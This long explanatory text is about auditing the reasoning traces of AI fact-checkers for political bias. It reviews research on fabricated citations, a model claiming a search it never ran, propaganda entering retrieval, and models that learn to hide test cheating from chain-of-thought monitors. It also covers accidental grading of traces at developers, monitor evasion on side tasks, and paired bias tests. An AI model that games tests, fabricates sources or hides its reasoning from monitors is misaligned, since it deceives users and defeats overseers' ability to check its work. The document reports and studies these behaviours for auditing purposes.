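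An auditor should not judge a trace by a single sentence, as one of the small model's successes shows. The document gave the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the claim gave it as 100°C. In its trace, the model first equated 100°C with 100°F, then correctly converted 100°C to 212°F and accepted the claim. An auditor who looked only at the verdict would miss the mistake, but rejecting every trace that contains a false statement would throw out this correct verdict.

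### Errors in the trace and errors in the source

Suppose a fact-checker calls the murder claim true and writes this trace:

> The newspaper counts 8 murders from January to March 2020 and 16 from January to March 2025. The murder rate therefore doubled in five years. The claim is true.

An auditor can reject this reasoning without opening a single page. Three months can't stand for a whole year, and the trace ignores the growth in population. Now suppose the trace reads:

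> The police table lists 40 murders in 2020 and 84 in 2025. The population grew from 500,000 to 525,000, so the rate rose from 8.0 to 16.0 per 100,000. The claim is true.

The method and the arithmetic are correct, but the model found the table on a website run by the candidate's supporters, who had copied the police table and changed 63 murders to 84. The auditor can discover this only by comparing the website's table with the original police table.

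This trace may be faithful, because the false figures did produce the verdict. A model that passes the faithfulness test of changing 63 to 84 follows whatever figures it reads, so a false table can mislead it. Faithfulness therefore helps an auditor trace the error to its source but does not prevent the error.

Models sometimes cite articles that do not exist. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three models to support or refute political statements using articles from ten news outlets. They then searched a news database for each headline the models cited. They found nothing similar for 3,990 of ChatGPT's 4,096 complete citations, 322 of Gemini's 344 and 1,795 of Claude's 1,805.

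The database search may have missed some real articles, but the models probably invented most of the headlines. These were small models from 2024 that cited articles from memory, so the rates don't apply to current fact-checkers with web search. ChatGPT and Claude also named left-leaning outlets more often than right-leaning ones. Since most of the headlines matched no real article, those outlets' actual coverage of the subject can't explain this preference.

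A model can also invent a search. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025), Llama 3.1 had to judge claims from memory, without a search tool. One claim was that the actor Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The model answered that it had found no credible sources "after conducting a thorough search". This looks like good practice, and an auditor would only discover that it was false by checking the tool log and finding no search.

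### When the search favours one side

In their main experiment, Bakke and Heggelund deliberately slanted a fact-checking system's search. The system first asks a model to write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then looks for real documents that resemble the article, so a one-sided article may lead to one-sided evidence. They ran 500 claims through the system and told the model to support each claim, refute it or present both sides.

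The overlap between the sets of documents from the supporting and refuting versions was 0.42, measured as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten documents that share six would have about the same overlap (6 ÷ 14 = 0.43), so changing the slant replaced roughly four documents in ten.

The verdicts changed much less. The original system supported 142 claims and refuted 334. Telling the model to support the claims increased the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points, or 20 claims, and reduced the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. Telling it to refute them changed each category's share by at most 0.8 points. These are net changes, so more individual verdicts may have changed than these figures show.

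Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the later stages may have focused on a few key documents, or that the different documents had much the same content. The type of collection probably mattered too. The system searched a fixed store of material gathered for fact-checking, where even a slanted query would mostly return relevant evidence. On the open web, the same query could lead to pages written to mislead.

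The model also treated the two sides unequally. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when told to write in support of them, but for only 2 when told to refute them. For example, it would not support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

This system needed the article arguing for a claim to find evidence, so if the model refused to write it because a true claim sounded dangerous, the system could find fewer documents supporting that claim. The effect on the final verdicts was small in this experiment. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and larger models may refuse less often or more evenly.

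An auditor would not find either problem in a trace from the final stage. The model could weigh every retrieved document fairly in that trace, and the trace still would not show that an earlier prompt had asked for one side or that the model had refused to write for the other. The operator would need to save the imaginary articles and the search results along with the trace.

### Material from propaganda networks

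Some publishers try to get false material into the documents that chatbots retrieve. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. All ten did so at least once, according to BGNES's *Russian misinformation infects AI chatbots*, and seven cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

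NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network had spread, so the 33% is not an error rate for everyday questions. A Pravda citation also does not prove that the network's strategy worked as intended, since a search may return propaganda because few reliable outlets have covered the subject.

Euronews reported in July 2026 that, according to researchers, Google's Gemini and other leading models had cited pro-Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

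An auditor can easily find some of these cases without reading any traces, by comparing the addresses in the tool log with a list of sanctioned outlets and known propaganda sites. This would miss some cases because the Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so the same story can reach a chatbot from an address that is not on the list.

Copying can also make a weak claim look well supported. Suppose the candidate's supporters publish the altered police table on one website and four other sites repeat it. The trace might then contain the line "Five sources agree that there were 84 murders in 2025." The count of pages would be accurate, but all five figures come from the same false table. To discover that, the auditor would have to open each page and trace its figure to the source. The operator should save a copy of every page the model reads,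 since the supporters could restore the correct figure before the auditor looks.

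## What happens when training rewards or penalises the reasoning text

How much an auditor can learn from a trace depends partly on how the developer trained the model. If training scores the wording of traces, a fact-checker may stop writing partisan remarks while its verdicts still depend on the speaker's party. Its traces would then look less biased, but an auditor would learn less from them.

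### How a score on the trace changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same prompt several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The grader may be a simple program or another language model. If it receives only the verdict, the reasoning affects the score only through its effect on the verdict, but if it also receives the trace, the wording can affect the score directly.

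Suppose a developer trains a fact-checker on claims like the murder claim:

1. The model writes eight traces for one claim, each ending in a verdict.
2. The grader awards a point for a correct verdict and deducts one for partisan reasoning in the trace.
3. Two traces contain the line "this party usually exaggerates crime", so each loses a point.
4. Training makes low-scoring traces less likely and high-scoring ones more likely.

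After training on thousands of claims, the line about the party no longer appears in the model's reasoning. The model may have stopped relying on the party, or it may only have stopped mentioning it. The grader can't distinguish these cases because it judges the party's influence by the reasoning text. Training can also remove the bias but leave the line in place, for example if the grader never sees the traces and penalises the model for giving the two parties different verdicts.

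The table shows invented results for 1,000 claims.

| Model | Verdicts changed by party | Of these, traces giving party as a reason | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| After training that reduced the bias | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| After training that removed only the wording | 100 | 2 | 2% |

An auditor who counted partisan traces would find six from one trained model and two from the other. The auditor would prefer the model with two, even though it is as biased as it was before training.

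The bias is more likely to survive if it helps the model earn points for its verdicts. Developers need an answer key for training, and published fact-checks are an obvious source. Suppose the key rates 60% of party A's claims false and 40% of party B's, perhaps because of which claims the fact-checkers chose to check. If the two parties make equal numbers of claims, a model with no useful evidence would match the key on 60% of them by guessing based on party, and on 50% by ignoring party.

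A developer might instead reward traces that sound even-handed. A biased model could earn that reward by adding a sentence in defence of each side before giving the verdict it would have given anyway. The reward could also penalise a fair model. In the murder example, the trace firmly rejects the candidate's claim because the figures contradict it, and a grader looking for balance might mark the trace down.

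Training that rewards balanced responses can also teach a model shortcuts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two rewards for reducing covert political bias, one for matching tone across paired political prompts and one for helpfulness. Used alone, the tone reward pushed the model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides framing, while the helpfulness reward made it argue uncritically for whatever position it was asked to support. According to the paper, combining the rewards blocked both shortcuts.

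### OpenAI's experiment with a monitor in the reward

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a monitor's judgment becomes part of the reward (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They used coding tasks, where a model can cheat by making software tests pass without fixing the code.

OpenAI researchers began by showing that reasoning traces were worth monitoring. They used GPT-4o to check for cheating in the records of attempts by OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases involving two widespread cheats when it could read the traces, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions and final outputs.

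In the main experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model to repair small collections of code. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. Their software then restored the original tests and reran them. If code that had passed now failed, they counted the attempt as cheating. This let them measure cheating without relying on the reasoning trace.

One study compared two training runs. In the first, the model earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, but it described the cheating openly in its traces, and halfway through training a monitor reading only the traces caught almost every case. In the second, the model also had to avoid triggering the monitor. It cheated less than the first model and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share that the monitor caught fell to almost zero.

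Early in training, before the damage appeared, the model trained with the monitor's penalty was more capable than the one trained without it and cheated no more. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could stop at that stage if they had an independent measure of cheating, but most tasks have none. They conclude that developers may do better to use traces only for monitoring, even if the model performs somewhat worse.

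The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter after training, drawing up to 32 solutions until one passed. By the middle of training, the openly cheating model often failed to produce any solution that passed. The model trained against the monitor always produced one, so the filter barely reduced its cheating.

An operator who trained a fact-checker in this way might see fewer flagged traces and conclude that the bias had gone. Swapping the party in a set of claims would measure the bias without relying on the trace, just as undoing the edits to the tests does for cheating. A fact-checker may also lose the informative wording more easily than a coding model does. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheating to be harder without readable reasoning, but choosing between "half true" and "mostly false" takes very little reasoning.

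### When grading the trace does no harm

Other experiments have trained models under similar pressure without damaging their traces. The results seem to depend on how the reward for the trace relates to the reward for the answer:

- **The rewards conflict** if a high-scoring trace can't describe the reasoning that earns a high score for the answer. In the OpenAI experiment, cheating helped the model pass the tests, but writing about cheating lost it the reward.
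- **The rewards are independent** if the model can satisfy the trace reward and still describe its reasoning accurately. A rule that traces must be in capital letters is one example.
- **The rewards are aligned** if writing a high-scoring trace also helps the model get the answer right, as when a grader rewards sound steps and penalises faulty ones.

Experiments in 2026 tested these predictions on two artificial tasks, inserting security flaws into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy, which may be why some earlier studies found no loss of monitorability.

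Applied to a fact-checker, the same reasoning gives these predictions.

| Trace reward | Verdict reward | Relationship | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partisan remarks | Matching an answer key that party helps to predict | Conflict | The remarks disappear but the bias stays |
| Equal weight for both sides | Correct verdicts when the evidence is one-sided | Conflict | Traces stop showing what decided the verdict |
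| A fixed order of headings | Correct verdicts | Independent | Little change |
| Figures that match the documents | Correct verdicts | Aligned | Traces become more useful |

The predictions assume that the model initially writes down the reasoning it needs. That is reasonable for the arithmetic in the murder claim, but less so for a partisan leaning that needs no written steps. If the leaning never appeared in the traces, training would have no wording to remove.

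Researchers have long argued that grading each reasoning step is safer than grading only the answer, because a model rewarded only for correct answers can reach them through bad reasoning. Baker and colleagues think their result complicates this view. The two positions are compatible if the grader checks claims it can verify, such as whether the police table lists 63 murders. A grader judging whether a trace sounds fair has no comparable source to check against.

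A developer can also train against bias without grading what the trace contains. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) plants a cue that points to one answer and then scores the model's answer:

- If the cue is wrong, the model gains points for the correct answer and loses the same number for following the cue.
- If the cue is right, the model loses points for a wrong answer but gains no bonus for the correct one. A bonus could teach it always to follow the cue.

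Software checks that the response contains a reasoning section and a readable answer, but not whether the reasoning is good. For a fact-checker, the cue could be a line in which a supporter of the candidate insists that the murder claim is true. The reward would discourage the model from following the supporter, but not from mentioning the supporter in its trace.

Training can also produce traces that mislead a monitor without leaving anything out. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) examined models trained on preferences that conflicted with written principles in their prompts, and found that the models wrote plausible justifications for breaking the principles. Smaller monitors often accepted these justifications, although they would have recognised the violations from the responses alone. A misleading trace could even be faithful, if the model really did reason its way to the wrong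 answer. An auditor using a small model as a monitor could guard against this by having it assess the verdict and the evidence before it reads the trace.

### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

Training that grades only a model's answers can still change its reasoning traces, because the same network writes both. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports experiments on small artificial tasks that penalised models for mentioning in their answers that they had used a certain form of cheating. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, even though it was relevant to the task.

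*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two explanations for this effect. A model that learns to write acceptable answers may write its traces the same way. And because the answer comes after the trace, an acceptable-looking trace may make an acceptable answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The researchers tested two remedies, which improved monitorability in two of three settings with equal or better task performance, according to their summary, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*.

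Operators of AI fact-checkers have good reasons to reward or penalise the justifications their models publish. For example, an operator would not want a justification to say that a party usually exaggerates crime. The results above suggest that penalising such lines could also remove them from the reasoning traces, where an auditor would want to find them. The traces of an AI note writer trained on Community Notes ratings might change in a similar way, even though the raters see only the note.

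Limits on length also put pressure on the reasoning text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning. They then had another model grade its traces for coverage and legibility, as in Emmons and colleagues' study, and combined the two grades into a score from 0 to 4.

| Test | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
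|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The losses after 200 steps were modest, at 8% for the science questions and 2% for the mixed subjects. But a model under pressure to be brief could keep the arithmetic about murders, drop a passing remark about the party and score almost as well.

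Even a routine training setting might affect whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The reasoning did not match the cheating in that run, but it did in the run without the penalty. The finding is preliminary because it is based on only two runs.

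Baker and colleagues mention that using a monitor to decide what to fix is another source of pressure. If an operator corrects a fact-checker only where the monitor has found partisan reasoning, the corrections will reduce the biases that appear in traces but not the others. A later audit may then find fewer suspect traces even if most of the bias remains. Baker and colleagues had not seen this effect in practice.

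### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can also grade traces without meaning to. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included models trained to predict which responses people prefer. The error affected tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

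Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect. In one test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning text, which suggests it was using words in their ordinary sense, though the text could still have left things out. In another test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With long traces, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic does not attribute the increase to the error.

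The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and says that monitoring the reasoning does not reliably show whether a model is attempting something harmful. It makes a weaker claim about Mythos Preview, that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't reasoning about it through a long series of steps.

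Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which cites two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed reasoning traces to grading in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and apparently arose because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid grading traces.

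Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received could have revealed the largest error. The chance of finding at least one trace is 99.98% if 8% of samples contain one, but only 1% if 0.01% do. In a second proposed check, which also works on a large scale, the developer changes only the trace and sees whether the score changes. An operator training a fact-checker could run this check on every grader before using it.

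One of the critics, Ryan Greenblatt, guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. He gives more weight to training that rewards the models' ordinary answers, because the models sometimes reason there. The article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure.

OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect the grading of reasoning traces, applied it to past training runs and found that some graders had seen the traces. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of training samples. These details come from an outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

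OpenAI looked for damage in four ways:

- It compared graders that could see the traces with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards.
- It measured monitorability at different stages of the affected training, using the score developed by Guan and colleagues, and found that it stayed fairly constant.
- It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again without the mistake and got a similar score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
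- It deliberately graded traces in separate experiments, all but one of which exposed more samples than the accident had in any released model. The properties of the traces that it measured did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

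The review's remaining concern was about rare remarks. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected samples and the grader penalised only those samples. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 in every million training samples (the review gives 150, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 15). The model could learn to leave those remarks out, even though the average reward would hardly change and the monitorability score might not change either. The reviewers put the chance of such an effect at about 3%. They also noted that their favourable assessment relied on some statements from OpenAI that the public can't check.

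Partisan remarks could disappear in the same way if they appear in only a few traces. OpenAI's tests provide little evidence of whether this happened, because the monitorability score does not include a party label. None of the three areas of work affected by Anthropic's error involves rating political claims. Monitorability can also fall from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

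### Training for better monitorability

Anwar and colleagues' main experiments, published in October 2026, tried to reverse this kind of damage. They turned the information-theoretic account of monitoring into a reward. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and a trace earns a high score if it makes its own output more likely than the other traces do:

reward = log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)

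Here p(o | x, z) is the probability of output o after prompt x and trace z, and p̄(o | x) is the average probability of that output across all traces in the group. The researchers also divide by the length of the output. Suppose the fact-checker writes four traces for the murder claim, and one leads to the verdict "false". That verdict has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 after the others, so the average is 0.5. Ignoring length, the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59. If the verdict had a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

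A cap on the reward focuses the training on the least informative traces. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, and so from giving its words new meanings. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

In one experiment, the researchers retrained a small model that they had already trained to pass coding tests while avoiding a monitor, much as in OpenAI's experiment. The table shows the average results.

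| Model | Attempts that cheat | Genuine solutions | Cheating caught by monitor | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 851 attempts per 1,000 to about 167, mostly because the model cheated far less often. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

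The method also worked on a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects. False denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the rest, up from 39.5%. For the model trained to reason briefly, retraining recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 23.6% on competition mathematics.

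The researchers also tried the method on models they had not damaged first. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether a model's response would be safe. The results were less clear for Scruples, the ethical-judgment test on which OpenAI had reported very low monitorability. When a cue favoured one answer, the share of traces containing a step that measurably affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlapped and the traces more than doubled in length.

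Anwar and colleagues caution that most of their models had faults created for the experiment, and say they don't know whether the gains would survive further training. Another difficulty for fact-checking is that the reward compares traces written for the same prompt, so the candidate's party is the same in all of them. If the party pushes every run equally towards "mostly false", naming it doesn't help predict how one run's verdict will differ from another's, so the reward gives the model no reason to name it. Training could therefore make the traces more informative about the arithmetic without improving what they reveal about partisan bias.

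An operator who uses this method should also audit the fact-checker again afterwards. The coding model behaved differently after retraining, and a fact-checker's verdicts might change too. Its new traces would then be poor evidence of why the earlier version gave its verdicts.

### The experiment that would test a fact-checker

No published experiment appears to have rewarded or penalised a fact-checker's traces and then measured its political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* comes closest, but it bases its rewards on the model's responses to political prompts, not on the reasoning behind verdicts. The predictions about fact-checkers are therefore inferences from coding and other tasks.

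A direct test would start with an open-weight reasoning model and a large set of political claims with their evidence. Researchers would train four versions that differ only in the reward:

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Points for correct verdicts |
| Partisan wording | The same, minus a penalty for partisan remarks in the trace |
| Checked figures | The same as verdict only, plus points for figures that match the documents |
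| Party swap | The same as verdict only, minus a penalty when swapping the party changes the verdict |

At regular intervals during training, the researchers would test each version on new claims with the party swapped. They would record how many verdicts changed and use a monitor not involved in training to count how many of the relevant traces gave the party as a reason. They would test frequently because the OpenAI model improved before its traces stopped being informative. They would also run identical prompts twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. Because Anwar and colleagues' results varied considerably between runs, they would repeat each training run several times.

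If changing the party named in a claim changes 5% of verdicts, testing 4,000 pairs of claims would give about 200 changed verdicts. That is enough to estimate how often the reasoning cites the party as a factor to within about 7 percentage points. Suppose the version trained only on verdicts changes 200 verdicts and cites the party in 80 of them, or 40%. If the version also penalised for partisan wording changes 200 verdicts but cites the party in only 10, the penalty has removed most of the evidence without reducing the bias. If it changes 40 verdicts and cites the party in 16, which is also 40%, the penalty has reduced the bias without making the remaining cases harder to find.

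The whole experiment should use two answer keys, one in which party helps to predict the correct label and one in which it doesn't. If conflicting rewards cause the damage, the partisan-wording version should lose its acknowledgements but keep its bias mainly with the first key. If this happens just as often with the second key, a balanced answer key would not be enough to make grading the traces safe.

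## Paired tests that reveal bias without relying on the trace

Training can remove partisan remarks from a fact-checker's traces without removing the bias from its verdicts. Paired tests can still measure that bias because they compare the verdicts on two versions of a claim. The auditor can then use the traces to help explain the bias.

### Building the pairs

The two versions of a claim must deserve the same verdict. An auditor might vary any of three features.

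| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A Democratic candidate posts the murder claim | A Republican candidate posts it |
| Source label | The murder figures appear under one newspaper's name | The same figures appear under the name of an equally reliable newspaper |
| Political wording | A claim about the cost of housing "undocumented immigrants" | The same claim about "illegal immigrants" |

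Everything else stays the same in the two versions, including the city, the date and the order of the documents. Each goes into a new conversation, so the model can't compare them. A party label is easier to interpret than a politician's name, because a name also brings in that politician's record.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swapped politicians' names in fixed sentence templates. The models assigned more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones, though the test measured sentiment rather than judgements of truth. In *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) built pairs of logically equivalent inferences in English and German. In each pair, one conclusion favours the left and the other favours the right, so a fair model should give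 both inferences the same label.

The auditor also has to decide whether to supply the documents or let the model search for them. If both versions come with the same saved documents, any bias must arise when the model reads and judges them. If the model does its own searching, the test covers the whole system, but the two versions may retrieve different pages by chance. Running the test both ways helps locate a bias. If changing the party affects the result only when the model searches, the auditor should start with the tool logs.

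### Counting the verdicts that change

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 claims twice each, once from party A and once from party B, and gets these invented results.

| | False for party B | True for party B |
|---|---|---|
| **False for party A** | 300 | 40 |
| **True for party A** | 15 | 645 |

The model changed its verdict in 55 pairs. It rated 40 claims false only when they came from party A, and 15 false only when they came from party B. The net effect is (40 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points against party A.

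Models sometimes change their answers by chance, but if the party made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b pairs going one way and c the other:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 25² ÷ 55 = 625 ÷ 55 ≈ 11.4

Without a real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 11.4 less than once in 1,000 tests. The 95% margin of error puts the net effect between about 1.1 and 3.9 points. If the 55 pairs had split 28 to 27, the statistic would be 0.02. The model would be just as unstable, but the auditor would have no evidence of overall partisan bias. It might still be harsher on party A about crime and on party B about taxes, so the auditor should test each topic separately too.

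Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tries 20 irrelevant features will find, on average, one that looks significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 20 tests it is 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The party result has a probability of about 0.0008 under chance alone, so it passes. With 100 features the threshold would be 0.0005, and the same result would fail.

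### Loaded words in German claims

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether politically loaded words change a model's verdict. They took German claims from news articles, social media and fact-checking data, and replaced one noun in each with a euphemism (a milder word) or a dysphemism (a harsher one). For example, changing "social contributions" to "mandatory contributions" shifts the claim to the political right.

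Most of the swaps were unusable. One annotator judged that the facts stayed the same in 31.4% of 3,677 claims. A second annotator agreed on about four-fifths of those, which left 930 pairs. The researchers dropped swaps such as "social assistance" for "Hartz IV", because Hartz IV is only one kind of social assistance. Five annotators then recorded which way each swap moved the claim politically and whether either word was judgmental. They agreed only weakly about direction, with a score of 0.224 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

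Six models rated both versions true or false, three times each. They were GPT-4o mini, OpenAI o4-mini, Mixtral 8x22B, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Judgmental words made all six more likely to answer "false". Political leaning had a significant effect in only three, and the direction varied:

- **o4-mini** favoured left-leaning wording on social topics. When the prompt asked it to be objective, it favoured right-leaning wording on economic topics.
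- **Llama 3.3 70B** favoured left-leaning wording overall, but with the objective prompt it favoured right-leaning wording on economic topics.
- **Llama 4 Maverick** favoured left-leaning wording. With the objective prompt, it failed to give a valid answer 92% of the time.

The results include 33 tests of political leaning across models, prompts and topics. Chance alone would make about one of them significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.025, but six were significant. Although the tests overlap and any single result could be a fluke, the models probably have some political bias. Asking the models to be objective did not remove the effect of judgmental words.

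That effect may be justified. The annotators' rules allowed pairs such as "government" and "puppet government", and the second term adds the claim that someone else controls the government, so a model has good reason to be more sceptical of it. All six models also gave the reworded claims lower ratings on average, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. An auditor could avoid this problem by rewording both versions.

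Jakob and colleagues gave the models no documents, so their results don't show whether loaded words still matter when a fact-checker has evidence to read.

### The same text from different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, kept the text fixed and changed only its stated author. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. One named no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

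Average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer when no author was named. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The table shows the change for politics and international relations, compared with no stated author.

| Model | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
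| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

The largest drop came from DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". In the second case, it reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. An auditor could have found this bias by reading the trace, which included the source as a reason.

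The direction of the bias also depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people (+1.2 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (−1.5 points). A fact-checker's bias on crime claims may therefore be a poor predictor of its bias on foreign policy.

The ratings measure agreement with opinions rather than verdicts on facts. The table's comparison also changes two things at once, adding an author and making that author Chinese. Comparing "a person from China" with "a person" isolates nationality, and agreement fell there too. For the same reason, an auditor looking for partisan bias should compare one party with the other, not just with an unsigned claim.

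### Errors on economic questions

Auditors can also look for bias in a model's mistakes across different questions if they have an independent answer to each. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. A model was given a description of the setting and had to predict whether one factor raised another, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects.

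Four language models labeled the results that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. These expectations differed for 1,056 findings. For instance, the market side expects a minimum wage increase to reduce hiring, while the intervention side expects employment not to fall. The published result matched the intervention side's expectation in 507 cases and the market side's in 371.

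On average, the 20 models tested got 70.3% of the findings that matched the intervention side right, and 59.8% of those that matched the market side. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the intervention side. The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare but only 1.0 in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the market side, and the most recent models generally moved in that direction.

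These are two groups of different questions rather than pairs, so the market findings might be harder to predict. To check this, Lee and colleagues matched 352 findings from each group by subject and by a model's rating of their difficulty. The gap was still 9.5 points.

A gap in accuracy could also arise because the models learned what journals tend to report, rather than because they prefer one side. The intervention side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases. A model that knew nothing about the individual findings but picked intervention at random 57.7% of the time would get 57.7% of the cases right where intervention was correct and 42.3% of the others, a gap of 15.4 points. But its wrong answers would split about evenly between the two sides, while 15 of the 20 models erred more often towards intervention. An auditor could test for partisan bias more directly by turning each finding into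 a claim and attributing it to each party in turn.

### Looking for biases nobody has proposed

The tests so far work only if someone thinks of the right feature. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They studied hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by seven models, not fact-checking, but the method needs only a set of inputs and a decision to measure:

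1. **Generate hypotheses.** Software sorts the inputs into ten groups and selects three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might sway a biased person.
2. **Build pairs.** A second model writes two versions of each input, one that promotes the feature and one that diminishes or removes it. A third model checks up to 100 pairs per feature and rejects the feature unless at least 75% of them isolate it well. This step eliminated 235 of 556 features.
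3. **Remove openly used features.** The tested model answers the original inputs. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its traces, the feature is out.
4. **Test the decisions.** McNemar's test compares the discordant pairs, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of features. Testing starts with a small sample and stops early if the effect is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant.
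5. **Check the traces behind changed decisions.** Another model reads both traces in each discordant pair. If the traces cite the feature as a reason in more than 30% of these pairs, the influence counts as verbalised.

Features that survive all five steps are unverbalised biases. The researchers found 52 of them, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points.

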